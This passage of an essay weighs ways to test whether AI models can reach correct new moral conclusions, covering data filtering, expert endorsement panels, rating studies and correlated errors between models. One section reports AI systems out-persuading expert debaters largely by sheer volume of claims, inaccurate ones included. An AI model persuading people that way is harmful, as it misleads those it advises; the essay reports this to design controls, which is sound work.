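Each filtered model would need a control trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed, as in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. The tester should also ask about pest control and eating meat, where the principles leave more room for argument. A model that condemned everything done to animals might do so only because it lacked the counterarguments.

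The hardest decision is what counts as animal ethics. Philosophical essays and campaign leaflets clearly do, but a children's story about a beaten horse also teaches that hurting animals is wrong, as do news reports of people fined for starving their dogs. Everyday language carries moral views about animals too. Dictionaries often define cruelty as causing pain to people or animals, and "humane" is a standard word for the decent treatment of livestock. By contrast, "they treated us like animals" implies that animals can be treated worse than people. A filter that removed all this would also remove much ordinary English. Removing every mention of animal pain would go too far, because the model would then not know that animals feel pain, and its failure would not be evidence about its moral reasoning.

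A filter that caught 99.9% of 10 million relevant passages would still leave 10,000. The tester could train several models with increasingly strict filters and see how quickly the model's verdict weakens. If it weakened in step with the number of passages left, the model was probably relying on them. If it stayed much the same until the tester also removed the text on cruelty between people, that would be good evidence that the model had inferred the verdict from that text.

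The same test would be harder for the neighbour's duty. A filter can usually find writing about animal ethics by its label or by searching for animals, but writing about unpromised favours has no label, and the relevant sentence could be in a sermon, a divorce memoir or a bus company's guidance for volunteers. To remove every statement of the duty, the tester would first have to find them all, which is the same problem that made an empty search inconclusive. A broader filter could remove everything about favours, carers and lifts to the clinic, but it would also remove much of what the model needs to understand the question.

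## Whether experts endorse a surprising conclusion on reflection

Retraining a model without certain documents can help explain where a moral claim came from, but it cannot show that the claim is right, so someone has to judge that. One proposal is to find ethics experts who are surprised by the claim, let them study the argument and the objections, and see whether they come to accept it. Their initial surprise matters because experts who agree at once may just be recognising a common opinion.

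The driver's duty to give her neighbour notice is not surprising enough for this test. But suppose the model generates a stronger claim, that someone who tends to quit things without warning should never offer the first lift. This sounds wrong, because the neighbour is much better off with three years of lifts and one bad day when they stop than with no lifts at all. The model's argument is that we blame people for making promises they will probably break, and that an unreliable person who starts doing a regular favour does much the same thing. If an ethicist dismisses the claim at first but accepts it after trying for a month to refute it, she has endorsed it on reflection.

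### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls gave the standard account of this kind of reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are calm, know the relevant facts and have nothing to gain from the answer. His examples include the judgments that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. People then look for principles that would explain these judgments. The principles and judgments rarely fit at first, so people go back and forth, revising whichever they are less sure of, until the two agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. He took the idea from Nelson Goodman, who in 1955 had given a similar account of how logical rules are justified.

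The ethicist in the example might begin with three beliefs:

1. It is wrong to take on a responsibility that one will probably fail to meet.
2. A long-running favour creates a responsibility to give notice before ending it.
3. An unreliable person may offer her neighbour a lift.

These beliefs conflict if the lift is likely to become a habit. She can give up the third, which amounts to endorsing the model's claim. Or she can restrict the first to cases where the other person ends up worse off overall, and then the claim no longer follows. Rawls's method doesn't determine which revision is better, so she has to decide which belief she would find hardest to abandon.

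Rawls later distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow kind, a person only makes her own opinions consistent, while in the wide kind she also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them. An endorsement test needs the wide kind, since an expert who never looks at the opposing theories has not considered the objections.

Experts' endorsement of a conclusion on reflection might be evidence that it is correct, because calm and well-informed judgments are less likely to result from anger, self-interest or a misreading of the case. If the conclusion fits many such judgments, it can be wrong only if many of them are wrong too, or if they support it less well than they seem to.

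The obvious objection is that people can be consistent and wrong. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that making a set of fictions coherent doesn't make them true. Bentham's Bulldog raises the same problem for AI systems in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. Their reasoning might only make their beliefs more coherent without correcting wrong starting points. A panel of reformers in 1927 could have studied compulsory sterilisation for months, read Chesterton's attack on it, and still endorsed the policy. Reflection would have removed their careless mistakes but probably not their shared assumption that some people should not be born.

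### A dilemma about what experts can recognise

A deeper problem is that the test requires experts to both be surprised by a claim and accept it. If the model's claim follows from what the experts already believed, it was arguably implicit in human thought, and the model has only drawn it out. If it doesn't follow, the experts seem to have little to judge it by. On this reasoning, the test can only certify claims that were not really new.

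The first half of the dilemma would also rule out new knowledge in mathematics. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy suggests doubling the sides, then sees that this makes the area four times as large. Socrates leads him, by steps he accepts, to the right answer, which is to build the new square on the diagonal of the old one. This answer follows from what the boy already accepted about squares, but he did not know it when they started. A proof gives people knowledge by showing them consequences they had not seen. In ethics, a familiar principle may likewise lead to a new verdict.

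The comparison is limited because moral premises are less certain than the boy's. He can check each step by looking at the drawing, and he has no reason to doubt the premises. If a moral argument rests on five independent premises and an expert is 90% sure of each, she can be only about 59% (0.9⁵) sure that they are all true. When the conclusion seems absurd to her, she may reasonably decide that one of the premises is false, as the ethicist does when she restricts her principle about responsibilities. A surprising argument therefore often shows only that some beliefs conflict, and experts can resolve the conflict in more than one way.

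The second half of the dilemma leaves out a third possibility. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. He described two cases in which a person has a justified belief that is true by luck. Most philosophers who read the paper agreed that these people lacked knowledge, even those who had accepted the theory. Gettier's conclusion did not follow from their theory, and they judged it by considering a case that was new to them.

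Moral examples can work in the same way. An ethicist who has never thought about an unreliable driver is still inclined to judge her one way or the other, and a well-chosen case reveals that inclination. The inclination is hardly an idea already in the record, since people may never have written down the case or their response to it. So experts can have a basis for judging a claim even when it contradicts their stated views.

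Bentham's Bulldog makes the related point that it is easier to recognise that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to write philosophy at his level. If this holds generally, experts could assess arguments somewhat better than their own. The essay uses this idea to propose what it calls an escalating ladder, in which philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, the best of these systems grade the next generation, and so on. The graders should reward skill rather than agreement with their own conclusions.

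Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian might be no better or worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. If so, arguments could become more skilful at each rung of the ladder without getting any closer to the truth. This also limits the endorsement test, because an expert can call an argument excellent without accepting its conclusion. A tester should ask her about both.

### How people have rated models' moral advice

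The trials so far ask people to rate ordinary moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and a university student the other. The researchers had collected passages from 68 students and chosen the best one for each act, but they always used GPT-4's first answer. For each pair, participants picked the better passage on ten qualities, such as fairness and intelligence, or said they had no preference. The researchers did not tell them that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed.

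Counting each choice of GPT-4 as +1 and each choice of the student as −1 gives a total between −10 and +10 for each quality. The average total was about 3.0 for intelligence, 2.1 for agreement and zero for compassion. A typical participant therefore agreed with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than with the student, which is a clear but far from unanimous preference. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants identified the computer's passage more than half the time.

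GPT-4's passages were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324, and 70% of participants later said that word choice differed between the two sources. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the ratings to style. Whether or not style explains the ratings, the study did not test any surprising conclusions. For example, one pair of passages explained why it is wrong to hold a man at gunpoint to get money for drugs. Participants already agreed that this is wrong, so they were only comparing explanations.

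Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 of these dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but the difference in nuance was not significant. Scientific American quotes the researchers' view that models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The ratings alone are weak support for this, because the researchers recruited the raters from the public online, and people can prefer one adviser's manner without being able to tell whose advice is right.

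Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, did ask experts. Some of the columns that Dillion and colleagues used may predate the end of GPT-4o's training data, so the model could have read Appiah's answers. To avoid this, Meincke and colleagues took 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to his style. Of the academics and clergy they asked to rate the material, 17 responded. Business students and people recruited online rated it too, and none of the raters knew who had written what.

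Across all the groups, participants rated GPT-4's advice an average of 0.11 points more useful than Appiah's on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison. The 95% confidence interval for their odds of preferring it is 0.51 to 3.00, or about 34% to 75% of the time.

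This is the closest these studies come to an endorsement test, but it falls short in two ways. The dilemmas were new to the model, but advice columns mostly apply familiar considerations to the details of someone's life. The experts also judged which advice was more useful without recording their earlier views, so their answers can't distinguish those who already agreed with GPT-4 from those whose minds it changed.

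### Whether experts' judgments are stable enough

An expert's endorsement is worth little if the expert would have withheld it after reading the same material in a different order. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers for this effect. In one case, a person diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In another, a person pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Philosophers were more likely to judge the two cases alike if they saw the footbridge case first. The order also influenced which general principles they later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a side effect more leniently than harm as a means. The effects were about as large for philosophers as for people without philosophical training.

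In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman imposed a short delay and encouraged some participants to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues did no better.

These results show that a tester can't assume a panel's judgments are stable just because its members have doctorates. They don't show that long reflection is useless, because they tested only a pause in a questionnaire, not a month of study. An ethicist may accept the model's claim about the first lift if she first reads about a man making a promise he will probably break, but reject it if she first reads about a lonely neighbour who enjoyed three years of company with an unreliable friend. The tester should show the two cases in one order to half the panel and in the reverse order to the other half, and count the endorsement only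 if it appears in both halves.

Experts also disagree, so the result may depend on who is on the panel. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a trainer's verdicts on cases. It could learn from only one ethicist at a time because it could not handle disagreement between two. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, general principles and entire moral frameworks. A panel of utilitarians would readily accept that an unreliable friend should offer the lift, since offering it does more good than harm, but a panel of Kantians might not.

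In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, the philosopher Daniel Kaufman argues more generally that philosophers have disagreed about every significant subject for millennia and will never agree on a "pile of truths". One commenter replies that this disagreement is a selection effect, because questions that philosophers once debated, such as whether matter is made of atoms, leave philosophy once people make enough progress on them. The same commenter doubts that anyone could exclude the rejection of chattel slavery from the pile. Another answers that even a moral consensus like this can collapse quickly.

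The commenter's example suggests that ethicists can agree, but gives little reason to think a panel could do so in a month. Instead of requiring agreement, a tester can look for panelists who move towards a claim that conflicts with their own theories. If utilitarians move towards a claim that goes against utilitarianism, that is better evidence than a large majority whose theories already favoured the claim.

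### Persuasion as a rival explanation

Experts might also come to accept a claim because the model is persuasive, whether or not the claim is right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something neutral.

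The strongest human persuaders in the first experiment were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policy stances themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed a stance and discussed it with an AI, 48% ended up supporting it.

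Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had meanwhile received about eight hours of coaching. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

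The participants were online volunteers discussing policy, and ethicists with a month to study one argument should be harder to mislead. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But a large number of arguments may still mislead an expert. A moral argument contains fewer facts than a policy argument, but a model can produce forty considerations for its claim as easily as forty statistics. An ethicist who can answer thirty-five of them may feel that the other five must count for something, although the model could have found five points that are hard to answer in favour of almost any claim.

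Post-training adds to this problem because developers have already selected the model for its ability to win approval. A panel's approval is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a source that had not been selected this way, just as a high mark is weaker evidence of a student's ability if he has spent a year learning what the examiner likes.

### Controls for persuasion

A tester can have the same model argue for the opposite claim, at the same length and with the same care. Half the panel reads the case against offering the first lift, and the other half reads the case for it. If each half moves towards the conclusion it read, the test has mostly measured how persuasive the model is.

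This comparison needs a correction. If the experts' average agreement with the surprising claim is 15 out of 100 before they read anything, an argument for the claim can raise the average by as much as 85 points, while an argument against it can lower the average by at most 15. A persuasive model would therefore seem to do better for the surprising side even if its arguments there were no better. To correct for this, the tester needs decoys, other moral claims that the experts find equally surprising. The tester should draw these at random from a long list before the model writes anything, so that nobody picks them for their merits. Most surprising moral claims are presumably wrong, so the rate at which the panel endorses decoys roughly indicates how easily the model could persuade the panel to endorse a wrong claim.

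That rate has a large effect on the value of an endorsement. Let a be the probability that the panel endorses a surprising claim that is right, and b the probability that it endorses one that is wrong. Then

odds that the claim is right after endorsement = odds before × (a / b)

Suppose that one such claim in ten is right and that a, the share of right claims the panel endorses, is 70%. If the panel also endorses 35% of wrong claims, its endorsement raises the probability that a claim is right from 10% to only 18%. If it endorses 5% of wrong claims, the probability rises to 61%. Endorsement by a panel that is easy to persuade is therefore weak evidence, even if its members are distinguished. It is harder to estimate a than the share of wrong claims endorsed, because the tester needs surprising claims that are known to be right. To estimate it, the tester could take arguments that specialists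 now accept and present them to experts from other fields who have not seen them.

Hiding the author is a simpler precaution, and Meincke and colleagues measured its effect. In their main study of 642 people, 72.6% preferred to get advice from a human expert when they had not seen any advice. When people saw the human's and the model's advice with each author labeled, 53.2% chose the human's. Without the labels, 46.3% did. The labels alone therefore lowered the share choosing the model's advice by about seven percentage points.

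Readers may still guess who wrote an argument. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people to identify the source of short answers to moral dilemmas and say whether they agreed with them. The answers came from humans and from two GPT-3.5 models. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They agreed less with answers they believed a model had written, regardless of the actual source. This belief may have lowered their agreement, or they may have attributed answers to a model because they disliked them. A tester could have human philosophers write some of the arguments, ask the panel to guess the author only after the final rating, and check whether endorsement depends on the guess.

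Finally, the tester should ask the experts again later, because the effect of persuasion can fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the policies for a third time, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

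Experts may rate a claim lower later because they have forgotten a good argument for it, so a fall in ratings does not prove that the argument was bad. At the later rating, the tester should ask each expert to write down the argument and the best objection from memory, then let her reread the original and rate the claim again. If an expert still accepts the conclusion but can't say why, her agreement no longer rests on reflection. If she can reconstruct the whole argument but no longer finds it convincing, that counts heavily against the claim.

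### Nodding along to an argument

In July 2026 Schwitzgebel gave a reason to distrust assent to AI-written philosophy in particular. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes him at length. He thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions because expert human authorship is evidence that a text's view is worth thinking about. Readers need this kind of evidence about evidence because they don't have time to check everything. He does not deny that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it.

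If he is right, hiding the author takes away information that the panel could reasonably use. That information matters a good deal to an editor with hundreds of submissions, but much less to a panel that has agreed to spend a month on one claim. The philosopher Dale Miller makes a similar point in the discussion below the article. He would take publication in a leading journal as such strong evidence of quality that it would no longer matter much whether a human wrote the paper.

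Schwitzgebel's other argument is more damaging to the endorsement test. He sees a "huge cognitive difference" between agreeing with a text as one reads it and writing it oneself. A reader lets an approximate word pass where a writer would have stopped to find the right one. He is discussing people who check a model's draft of their own ideas, but a panel that reads a finished argument and says whether it agrees is in the same position. A better procedure would give the experts only the claim at first and ask them to write the best cases for and against it themselves. If several of them then reached the conclusion, the model's prose could not have been what persuaded them.

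Another option is to use a model only as a source of moral hypotheses. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its tail, and chemists could test it without trusting dreams. On this view, the experts' own reasoning justifies the claim, and it hardly matters that a model suggested it. But chemists had experiments, whereas the experts have only the kind of reflection that this test is meant to assess.

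In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), the philosopher David Enoch argues that a person whose decision might wrong others should sometimes follow someone more reliable, even without understanding that person's reasons, because relying on her own judgment would put the others at greater risk. His argument concerns human advisers. If it also applied to models, an expert could sometimes act on a model's moral claim without endorsing it, but she would need evidence that the model was reliable about morality.

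Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman that might provide evidence for a surprising moral conclusion without relying on experts' approval. Developers would train several very advanced systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would see which system did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then ask it about morality. Its record on the checkable questions would be the reason to trust its moral answers. Bentham's Bulldog admits that a way of reasoning that works for forecasts may not work for ethics, where the right starting intuitions could matter more. He gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and places today's models above most undergraduates but below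 doctoral students.

### Publishing and judging AI-written philosophy

In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein explains that he supplied the thesis and worked with the model as a "heavy-handed supervisor" works with a doctoral student in some fields. He also developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. Because the central claim was his, the article's acceptance is no evidence that a model can reach a new one, even if the article is good philosophy. Daily Nous reports that the journal decided later that month to prohibit AI-authored content.

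The first AI Philosophy Competition gives models more freedom, since essays may be on any philosophical topic. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are organising it with funding from Forethought. Each entrant may submit up to three original essays, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. Entrants may guide the model, but it must do most of the writing. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

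The reports on method may be the most useful part, because they could show who supplied the thesis and how many drafts the entrant threw away. The prizes will show which essays the judges thought best, but not whether the judges accept the conclusions, since philosophers often admire arguments they think fail. The judges also know that every essay comes mainly from a model, and they will have no human essays for comparison.

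With small additions, though, the competition could test whether experts endorse a thesis on reflection. The judges could rate their agreement with each thesis before reading the essay, just after reading it, and again in the summer. They would need to rate the losing essays' theses too, because otherwise the organisers could not tell whether a thesis was convincing or a judge was easily convinced. The organisers would then search for precursors of any thesis that changed several judges' minds.

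### Conclusions that a model may not offer

Experts can endorse only the claims a model shows them, and training it to be harmless by current standards may prevent it from making some claims. A developer in Charleston in 1850 would have trained a model not to encourage slaves to run away, and would have considered this a safety measure. If current training suppresses unpopular moral claims, it probably keeps the panel from seeing many that should be suppressed and perhaps a few that are right.

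The LessWrong post that raised this worry also describes a small test. Its prompt starts with the case of Casimir Liszinski, a Polish nobleman executed in 1689 for writing a treatise against the existence of God. The model must then name things that are taboo even to discuss today and might be worth questioning, excluding views that any large group already holds. The example is a good choice because taboos about religion are now weak in Western countries, so it gives the model little hint about what to answer.

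The author ran the prompt ten times on each of five models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and sorted the answers into genuine taboos, mistakes and repeats, using as one rule of thumb whether the author would be uncomfortable posting the statement on Twitter. The models often named genuine taboos despite their training, although GPT-4o did badly. An earlier version of the prompt had produced stranger results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 once reported a taboo against saying that people can have a deeper relationship with a person than with a dog.

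Ten runs and one scorer provide little evidence, and the models are now old. The answers may not have been original. One reader had seen people openly question every example in the post, and the author suspects that all five models were trained on a list of dangerous ideas that Steven Pinker published in 2006. The author also left out the examples most likely to start an argument, so readers couldn't judge them.

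The test suggests that training against harmful output had not stopped these models from naming a taboo on request. It doesn't show that they would argue against one or bring one up when a user asked an ordinary moral question. Many people could list their own society's taboos without suspecting that any of them is mistaken.

The author would like to repeat the test on models trained only to be helpful. A tester could extend this to the endorsement test by asking two versions of the same model, one trained against harm and one not, for moral claims that most people would reject. An expert panel would then study all the claims without knowing which version produced each one. If the panel came to accept some claims that only the version without this training had offered, the training would be suppressing good ideas along with bad ones. The panel's ratings would have to be anonymous, because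 an ethicist may privately accept a taboo claim but not want her colleagues to know.

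## Whether independently trained models reach the same conclusion

A panel of ethicists needs a month to study one claim, and a persuasive model may still mislead the panel. Asking other models is quicker. Suppose a tester asks ten models from ten companies what an unreliable person should bear in mind before helping a neighbour, and all ten answer that she should never offer the neighbour a first lift. The claim is so odd that the models are unlikely to have all produced it by chance. One explanation is that the claim is right and each model worked it out, just as ten surveyors who measure a field separately get the same area because each has measured it correctly.

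Models can also agree on questions that have no correct answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time. Correctness can't explain this agreement, so the explanation must be something the models have in common. Before treating agreement as evidence for a moral claim, a tester has to show that a common cause of this kind is unlikely to explain it.

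### Huemer's argument from history

Moral philosophers have drawn the same inference from agreement between people. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that moral debate has tended to bring people's views together, so today's disagreements would probably end too if everyone were rational and fully informed. He thought the best explanation for this tendency was that there are moral facts that people can come to know.

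Michael Huemer gave the argument a historical form in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He was replying to debunkers, who hold that our moral beliefs come from emotions instilled by genes and culture, and that beliefs formed this way are unlikely to track objective facts. Huemer's evidence against them is the long shift towards liberal values, including the abolition of slavery and the spread of votes for women. He argues that debunkers can't explain why so many societies moved in the same direction. His own explanation is that liberal values are objectively correct and people gradually recognised this.

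Critics have offered other explanations of moral convergence. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the historical data better fit the view that there are no mind-independent moral truths. Some critics point to self-interest, which over time tends to produce social conditions that encourage empathy. Patrick Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, objects more generally that people's moral views can converge through causes that are not reasons. Anyone who infers truth from convergence therefore needs a further argument that the views converged for the right reasons.

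In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks rising wealth explains the changes better than moral learning does. He also doubts that opinions have converged, because he sees no clear evidence that they vary less now than they did thousands of years ago. Every society could have become more liberal while the differences between societies stayed as large as before.

These replies show that agreement is weak evidence until someone has ruled out its other causes, though none shows that liberal values are mistaken. Ruling out those causes is nearly impossible for history because nobody can run it again. Developers can retrain a model on text they choose, but present models were trained mostly on text written after the liberal shift. When ten of them condemn slavery, their answers largely repeat the agreement that Huemer started from, so treating those answers as further evidence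 would count the same evidence twice.

### Why separate training runs are not independent

A tester who consults ten models may be doing much the same as Wittgenstein's man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. Large training sets draw heavily on the same public web pages, encyclopedias and books, so one widely copied essay about unreliable friends could reach all ten models. Models also learn from one another's output, through tuning data and answers that users post online, so the claim about the first lift might have started as a single chatbot answer on a forum.

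Post-training makes models more alike because developers want similar things from them. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that making answers less toxic, more accurate and more relevant is desirable, but that each of these aims can reduce the set of likely outputs. This becomes a problem when it removes points of view that people might have needed. A moral claim could therefore appear in ten models because ten teams of raters preferred the same considerate tone and the cautious advice that goes with it.

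Asking one model repeatedly is no substitute for asking several. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a tuned model on questions that people answer differently. The model could describe this variation, but it gave the same answer in more than 94% of calls.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether the answers a model repeats most often are more likely to be correct. Fifty-three people from a graduate computing course each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models, using hard science and mathematics questions, for a total of 265,000 answers. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time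 in 77% of cases, and it was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. These models date from 2025, and better ones will make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the trial shows that a model can give the same answer very consistently and still often be wrong.

### How many independent models ten models are worth

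Statisticians have a standard way to discount evidence from sources that resemble one another. Suppose each of n models rates a claim, and each rating differs from the right one by an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the ratings has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective sample size is the number of independent models whose average would be equally precise:

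effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten models with a correlation of 0.6, this is

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4 ≈ 1.6

so asking nine more models after the first adds about as much as asking 0.6 of an independent one. Asking still more hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation of errors | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
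| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula applies to averages of ratings and treats every pair of models alike. For a claim that all the models simply accept, it is more useful to compare truth directly with a common cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something in the shared data or tuning makes every model accept the claim, whether or not it is right. Otherwise the models judge independently, and each accepts a right claim 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. If all n models accept the claim, the odds that it is right are multiplied by

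(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ)

One model's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by 6.2. Three unanimous models multiply them by 14.6, compared with 729 if there were no common cause. The multiplier then falls to 7.6 for ten unanimous models and 1.8 for thirty. If thirty models judged independently, at least one would probably reject even a correct claim, so unanimity suggests that they did not. A tester should therefore give more weight to agreement among three models that have little in common than to unanimity among many models.

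### What models get wrong together

To use either calculation, a tester needs to know how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three sets of answers. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other, Helm, with 71. In the third, 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions.

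On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard, whose questions usually had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company had an agreement rate on Helm only about two percentage points higher than two from different companies.

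The 60% is an agreement rate, not the correlation r that the formula needs. Correcting for chance agreement gives (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.4, but this still isn't r. The résumé ratings give a closer measure. Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, which would make all 20 models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

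That correlation is probably too high, because both remainders contain the error in the same human rating. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' ratings, the remainders would have a correlation of 0.5 even if the models' own errors were independent. The leaderboard figures may have a similar flaw. When the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, which would help explain why better models seem to make more similar mistakes.

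An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all of its 37 models got wrong. If the models had chosen randomly among the nine wrong options, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied by question, spread roughly evenly from about 23% to 100%. Here too, a faulty answer key might explain some of the cases where every model chose the same wrong option. Ding's check accounts for how popular each wrong answer was, not just for chance. The smaller GPT and Claude models still shared confident errors more often than that popularity would explain, though the check was exploratory.

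The exact correlation between models' errors is uncertain, but it is clearly well above zero. Nobody has an answer key for moral questions, so a tester can observe only whether models agree. The sensible approach is to take a range of correlations from questions with known answers and check whether the conclusion still holds at the highest one.

### Similar answers to open questions

Moral questions that ask for a new idea are more like creative tasks than multiple-choice questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended questions from real users to more than 70 models and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every question 50 times. The average similarity between embeddings of different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most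 answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines and training on text from other models as possible causes, but could not check this because companies keep their training details secret.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that similarity means little without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used as their baseline pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, the level the earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. Models with different ideas would therefore be expected to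 give answers about as similar as those at the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range, simply because they are answering the same question.

Some convergence remains after this correction, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each time metaphor compared time to. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and the rest used many rarer images. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used a river. A single idea therefore dominates even more than the first study suggested, which corrects the description of two clusters but doesn't make the models look more independent.

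Neither group asked people for a time metaphor, and many people would say "river" too. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett that did include people. It found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. The problem may be easing, as *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* reports that newer models produce more varied information than older ones, though still less varied than the results of a web search.

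A moral test should use the labelling method, recording the claim each answer makes, because a claim and its denial can have similar embeddings. It should also put the same question to people. If 80% of people who had never discussed unreliable drivers advised against the first lift, the same advice from ten models would need no special explanation.

### Seven models and 277 philosophers

A tester who doubts that ten models are independent might try to create variety by telling one to answer as a Kantian, another as a utilitarian, and so on. Shi and Haupt (2026) tested a version of this idea in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*. They collected the profiles of 277 professional philosophers and their published positions on up to 100 questions, from free will to capital punishment. They gave each profile, including the philosopher's specialisms and doctorate, to seven models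 and asked each model to answer the questions as that philosopher would. One of the seven was a version of another that they had tuned on philosophers' answers.

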